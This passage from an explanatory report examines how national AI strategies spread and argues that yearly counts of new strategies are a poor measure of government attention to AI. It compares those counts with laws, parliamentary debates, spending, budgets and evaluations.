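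Outside help is one reason strategies have reached poorer countries. Rwanda and Senegal wrote theirs with support from international organisations, which Hankins and colleagues say included the World Economic Forum, the German development programme FAIR Forward and a joint African and European digital initiative. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had also announced plans to assess how ready 50 countries were to apply its recommendations on AI ethics. Hankins and colleagues point out that some of these countries might publish ethical guidelines before they have a strategy, the reverse of the usual order.

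The UN Development Programme's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 national assessments completed between 2024 and 2026, with ten more under way. An assessment need not lead to a strategy, but the number gives some idea of how many governments are seeking advice.

More countries are preparing their first strategy. Iida and colleagues list the Bahamas, Panama and Venezuela as developing one, and Albania announced in August 2025 that its first was coming. In sub-Saharan Africa, 29 countries have a strategy in place or under development. That figure is much higher than the AI Index's six for the region, partly because it includes strategies still under development.

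The widest remaining gap is in the Pacific, where most small island states have no AI strategy. Tonga and the Solomon Islands cover AI in broader digital strategies, which a strict count would exclude. Fiji aims to publish its first AI strategy in 2027. Afghanistan and Turkmenistan have produced neither a strategy nor an action plan.

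## Whether strategy counts measure government attention

Many people use the number of strategies as a proxy for government attention to AI, which is harder to measure. Attention here means the time, money and political effort that a government gives to AI. The count shows roughly which governments have written a plan, but it is a poor guide to how much attention they give AI, and a worse one to whether that attention is rising.

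### The case for the proxy

Stanford HAI's 2023 AI Index presented trends in strategies as a way to gauge how much countries prioritise AI. A year later, Stanford HAI still called monitoring them "important for assessing how countries prioritize" AI's development and regulation.

There are decent reasons to think that strategy counts measure government attention. Writing a strategy takes official time, sometimes a lot. According to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of all 27 EU members, Poland set up an advisory group of more than 400 experts, and Denmark's task force included the central government, all five regions and 98 municipalities. A government that gives AI no thought is unlikely to go to such trouble. A strategy also usually names the ministry in charge, so parliament and the press know whom to ask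 about it.

Strategies are also easier to compare across countries than most other measures of government attention, because anyone can check, at least roughly, whether a government has published one. Stanford HAI could search the parliamentary records of only 80 countries, because the others had no public database, and it tracks public spending on AI only in the United States and parts of Europe. A comparison of spending would leave out most poorer countries.

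In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI added a warning that its strategy data show "policy intent rather than actual progress", because they record what governments published, not how well they carried it out. Strategy counts can still serve as a proxy for attention, since intending to act on AI is a kind of attention. The more serious problem is that the yearly count of new strategies fell while most other signs of attention rose.

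### Laws, parliamentary debates and hearings

For the 2024 AI Index, Stanford HAI also searched 128 countries for laws that mention AI. The last column of the table leaves out laws that mention AI only in passing.

| Year | New strategies | Laws mentioning AI | Laws with substantial AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 24 | 12 | 9 |
| 2020 | 14 | 26 | 18 |
| 2021 | 14 | 30 | 20 |
| 2022 | 6 | 39 | 21 |
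| 2023 | 8 | 28 | 20 |

Between 2019 and 2022 the number of new strategies fell by three quarters, while the number of laws more than tripled. The 2023 edition, which covered 127 countries, shows a similar rise in laws, from one in 2016 to 37 in 2022.

The number of laws fell, however, from 39 to 28 in 2023. Nearly all of the drop was in laws that mention AI only in passing, which went from 18 to 8. Stanford HAI rated only two of the 28 as highly relevant to AI.

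The newest law figures are hard to compare with the older ones because Stanford HAI changed its method in 2026 and covered only the G20 countries. The yearly number of laws in those countries went from none in 2016 to 11 in 2025. The country totals for the decade add up to 96, which is too many for a steady climb from zero to 11, so the number was almost certainly higher than 11 in some earlier year.

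Talk about AI in parliaments grew faster than lawmaking on it. Stanford HAI found 1,247 mentions of AI in the records of 80 countries in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023, and linked the increase to systems such as ChatGPT. The 2025 edition of its report gave a 21% rise in 2024, to 1,889 mentions, which implies a lower count for 2023 than the 2,175 reported earlier.

That last figure is lower than 2,175 because Stanford HAI revised the series. The 2025 edition covers 75 countries and gives 1,557 mentions for 2023. Comparing the previous edition's 2023 figure with the 2025 edition's 2024 figure would show a fall of 13% instead of a rise of 21%. Dropping five countries may not explain the whole revision, since they would have needed to average more than 120 mentions each. As with strategy counts, trends within one edition are more reliable than comparisons between editions.

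The United States shows most clearly what the strategy count misses. It entered the AI Index list under 2019 and can't enter again. Since then, by the figures in Stanford HAI's 2026 edition:

- The number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, and was still 102 in 2025.
- Federal agencies and the president issued 58 AI-related regulations in 2025, up from 25 in 2023 by the 2024 edition's count.
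- Federal spending on AI grants and contracts grew from about 0.8 billion dollars in 2019 to nearly 5.9 billion in 2024.

The White House also published a new AI Action Plan in July 2025. None of this changed the American entry in the count.

These other measures also have limitations. China has only one law in the G20 data for the decade, although its regulators brought in rules on deepfakes and on generative AI in 2023. The United Kingdom alone supplied 405 of the 2,175 parliamentary mentions that year, so the total depends heavily on a few parliaments that mention AI often. Laws also come later than debates, which may be why the two counts moved in opposite directions in 2023. No single series is enough to show how much attention governments pay, but parliamentary debates, American hearings and American spending all rose strongly after 2022, while the number of new strategies did not.

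### Why the yearly count can fall while attention grows

Each country is counted only once, so the number of new strategies in a year is the number of countries that still lack one multiplied by the share of them that publish. Unless someone revises the list, the number of countries without a strategy can only fall.

Suppose there are 100 countries, none with a strategy, and that governments become keener every year:

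| Year | Countries without a strategy | Share that publish | New strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 60% | 18 |
| 4 | 12 | 75% | 9 |

A government without a strategy is nearly twice as likely to publish one in the fourth year as in the first, yet the number of new strategies per year falls from 40 to 9. Someone who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that governments were losing interest.

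By the AI Index's dates, 184 of the 193 United Nations members had no national AI strategy at the start of 2019, and 24 of them (13%) published one that year. At the start of 2023, 126 had none, and 8 of them (6%) published one that year. If the share had stayed at 13%, the yearly count would still have fallen from 24 to about 16, because fewer countries were left without a strategy. The smaller pool therefore explains a little less than half of the fall from 24 to 8.

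The rest doesn't necessarily mean attention fell. The most interested governments and those with the most spare staff probably published first, so the countries still without a strategy in 2023 were on average smaller and poorer than those without one in 2019. Stanford HAI may also have missed some of the newest strategies. Still, the figures don't rule out that governments lost some interest in writing strategies, even as they became more interested in AI.

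Faveri and Bhasin (2026) provide a newer count and a cleaner test in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*. They searched 205 states, including some outside the United Nations, for documents that deal only with AI and cover a whole country. They found that 95 countries had published a strategy by the end of 2025 and another 30 had one in progress. Their totals for the end of 2020 and the end of 2022 were 49 and 68, close to the AI Index's 47 and 67.

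By those totals, 19 countries published a first strategy in 2021 and 2022, and 27 did so in the next three years, which is nine or ten a year in both periods. The pace hardly changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, although parliamentary mentions of AI nearly doubled in 2023. Some of the response may be delayed, because a strategy can take a year or more to write.

Much of the response to generative AI went into updating existing strategies, which does not change a count of countries. About half of the EU members told the OECD that generative AI had prompted them to revise their strategies. Czechia, Denmark, Ireland, Italy and Spain issued revised or new versions in 2024, and eight more members were working on theirs. Faveri and Bhasin count each update as a separate strategy. Among the English-language documents they analysed, the yearly number fell from a peak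 of 18 in 2019 to 5 in 2022, then rose to 12 in 2024. The AI Index's series does not show the rise after 2022.

The counts also do not reflect a strategy's size. The definition in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) does not require funding, so Canada's CAD 125 million programme and Japan's unfunded plan of the same month each add one to the count.

The total also doesn't fall when a government withdraws funding for AI. In August 2024, according to Stanford HAI, the United Kingdom's new government cancelled £1.3 billion that its predecessor had promised for technology and AI projects, including £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. The UK's 2021 strategy is still included in the count. The cancellation may not mean that ministers cared less about AI, since they argued that the previous government had not properly funded its promises, but a cumulative count would be the same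 either way.

### Budgets, targets and evaluations

A dedicated budget is better evidence of commitment than a strategy document, and many strategies don't have one. The OECD surveyed all 27 EU members between July and October 2024 and interviewed officials from 23 of them. It found that by December 2024, 24 members had adopted a national AI strategy but only 12 had a dedicated budget for it. The other governments fund AI through individual ministries or general digital programmes. The OECD points out that this makes AI spending hard to separate from other spending, so the missing budgets partly reflect how governments keep their accounts.

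The three members without a strategy were Croatia, Greece and the Slovak Republic. The AI Index had listed all three as having released one by the end of 2020. The OECD describes their AI policy as part of wider digital strategies, so the two bodies probably classed the same sort of document differently.

Targets are uncommon as well. According to the OECD, fewer than half of EU members use well-defined indicators to track their strategies. Austria, one of the exceptions, had completed 55 of the 65 measures in its plan. Malta tracks 72 action points, and Spain reviews its projects every quarter. *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), a study to help Brazil monitor its own strategy, found that only nine of the countries it reviewed had indicators or planned to define some. One of the most common indicators, the AI skills requested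 in job advertisements, appears in only five countries.

Evaluations, which test whether a programme met its aims, were rarer still a few years ago. Aaronson (2022), in *A Missed Opportunity to Further Build Trust in AI*, reviewed the 814 initiatives that 62 governments had reported to OECD.AI by the summer of 2022. The largest group, 174 initiatives, consisted of strategies and other planning documents. Thirty entries were blank and four were duplicates. Governments had labelled 48 initiatives as evaluated, but only 20 of these included a link. Aaronson followed the links and accepted four as actual evaluations with a clear method, or about 0.5% of the total.

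Only one of the four concerned a national AI strategy. CIFAR, which runs Canada's strategy, assessed it in 2020 with the consultancy Accenture. The other three covered a Canadian genomics organisation, a Danish innovation fund and Norway's data protection authority. The Norwegian one dates from 2011, before any country had a national AI strategy.

OECD staff who read an early version of the study replied that it might be too early to evaluate most of the initiatives, which had begun in 2019 and 2020, but that they encourage governments to evaluate them. Aaronson answered that some of the programmes were decades old. For example, governments had listed an Italian computing centre from 1969 and a Belgian research institute from 1984.

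The OECD's reply is fair for the strategies, because a five-year plan from 2020 was less than half finished in the summer of 2022. The reply is less convincing for the older programmes, and it doesn't explain why governments had labelled so many initiatives as evaluated when they could not produce the evaluations.

By late 2024 more than half of the EU members had told the OECD that they had evaluated their AI strategies, though few had published the results. This figure relies on governments' own reports, and when Aaronson checked similar claims, fewer than one in ten held up. If the reports are accurate, they would suggest progress and fit the OECD's earlier argument that evaluations would take time.

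A missing evaluation is also weaker evidence of inattention than a missing budget, because ministers can care a great deal about a programme and never check whether it worked. Aaronson's study mainly undermines the further assumption that the strategies counted achieved something.

Better measures may be coming, at least in Europe. The European Commission (2026) says EU members are using the OECD's findings as a baseline for updating their national plans. It also plans a new AI Observatory, which would use a method from the same collaboration to estimate public and private investment in AI. Investment figures would show when a government cuts back, which a count of strategies can't do.

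### Imitation and outside help

Governments may also publish strategies for reasons largely unrelated to their own interest in AI, such as copying their neighbours or responding to an international body that asks for a strategy and helps to write it. In its 2026 edition, Stanford HAI says "international cooperation, technical assistance, and policy diffusion" played an important role in the spread of strategies, but gives no data on how much each contributed.

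The contents of the strategies offer some indirect evidence. Faveri and Bhasin read 74 national strategies, all available in English, and recorded for each whether certain goals, approaches and principles were present or absent:

| Element | Strategies that include it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
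| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Copying would produce this much agreement, but so would governments facing the same technology and taking similar advice, and a national AI strategy is very unlikely to oppose research. The coding also makes the documents look more alike than they are, because a passing reference to ethics scores the same as a whole chapter on it. Faveri and Bhasin warn that similar policies can arise independently. Their study measures similarity and does not test why governments adopt strategies.

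The EU provides firmer evidence of outside influence. Its 2018 Coordinated Plan encouraged members to adopt a national AI strategy or add AI to an existing one, and 21 of the 27 told the OECD that they had taken the plan into account in their strategies. By the AI Index's dates, EU members published 11 of the 24 strategies in the peak year of 2019 and seven of the 14 in 2020. The plan may therefore have contributed substantially to the peak, alongside a worldwide surge of interest. But the OECD also found that domestic agendas largely drive the content of these policies, so the plan may have affected when governments wrote their strategies more than what they put in them.

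Timing alone can't prove the point, since some of those governments might have published in 2019 anyway. A stronger test would track every country year by year to see whether it becomes more likely to publish after its neighbours publish or after outside help arrives, compared with countries of similar income and administrative capacity. That would be difficult because the test depends on the order in which countries published, and the dates for countries such as Egypt and Ghana conflict.

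Defenders of strategy counts can reply that even an imitated strategy shows some attention. Officials have to attend meetings, adapt the text and get a minister to sign it, and a government with no interest could decline outside help. Rwanda had outside support for its strategy, but that is little evidence that its government was indifferent to AI. A first strategy may also create a team or council that keeps working on AI after the launch.

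This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the count is meaningless, but the count is still a poor measure of how much attention governments pay to AI, because the criteria are easy to meet and a country has to meet them only once. A government can also pay attention to AI without publishing a strategy. Andorra had passed three laws mentioning AI by the end of 2023, as many as Germany, while the AI Index still listed its strategy as in development.
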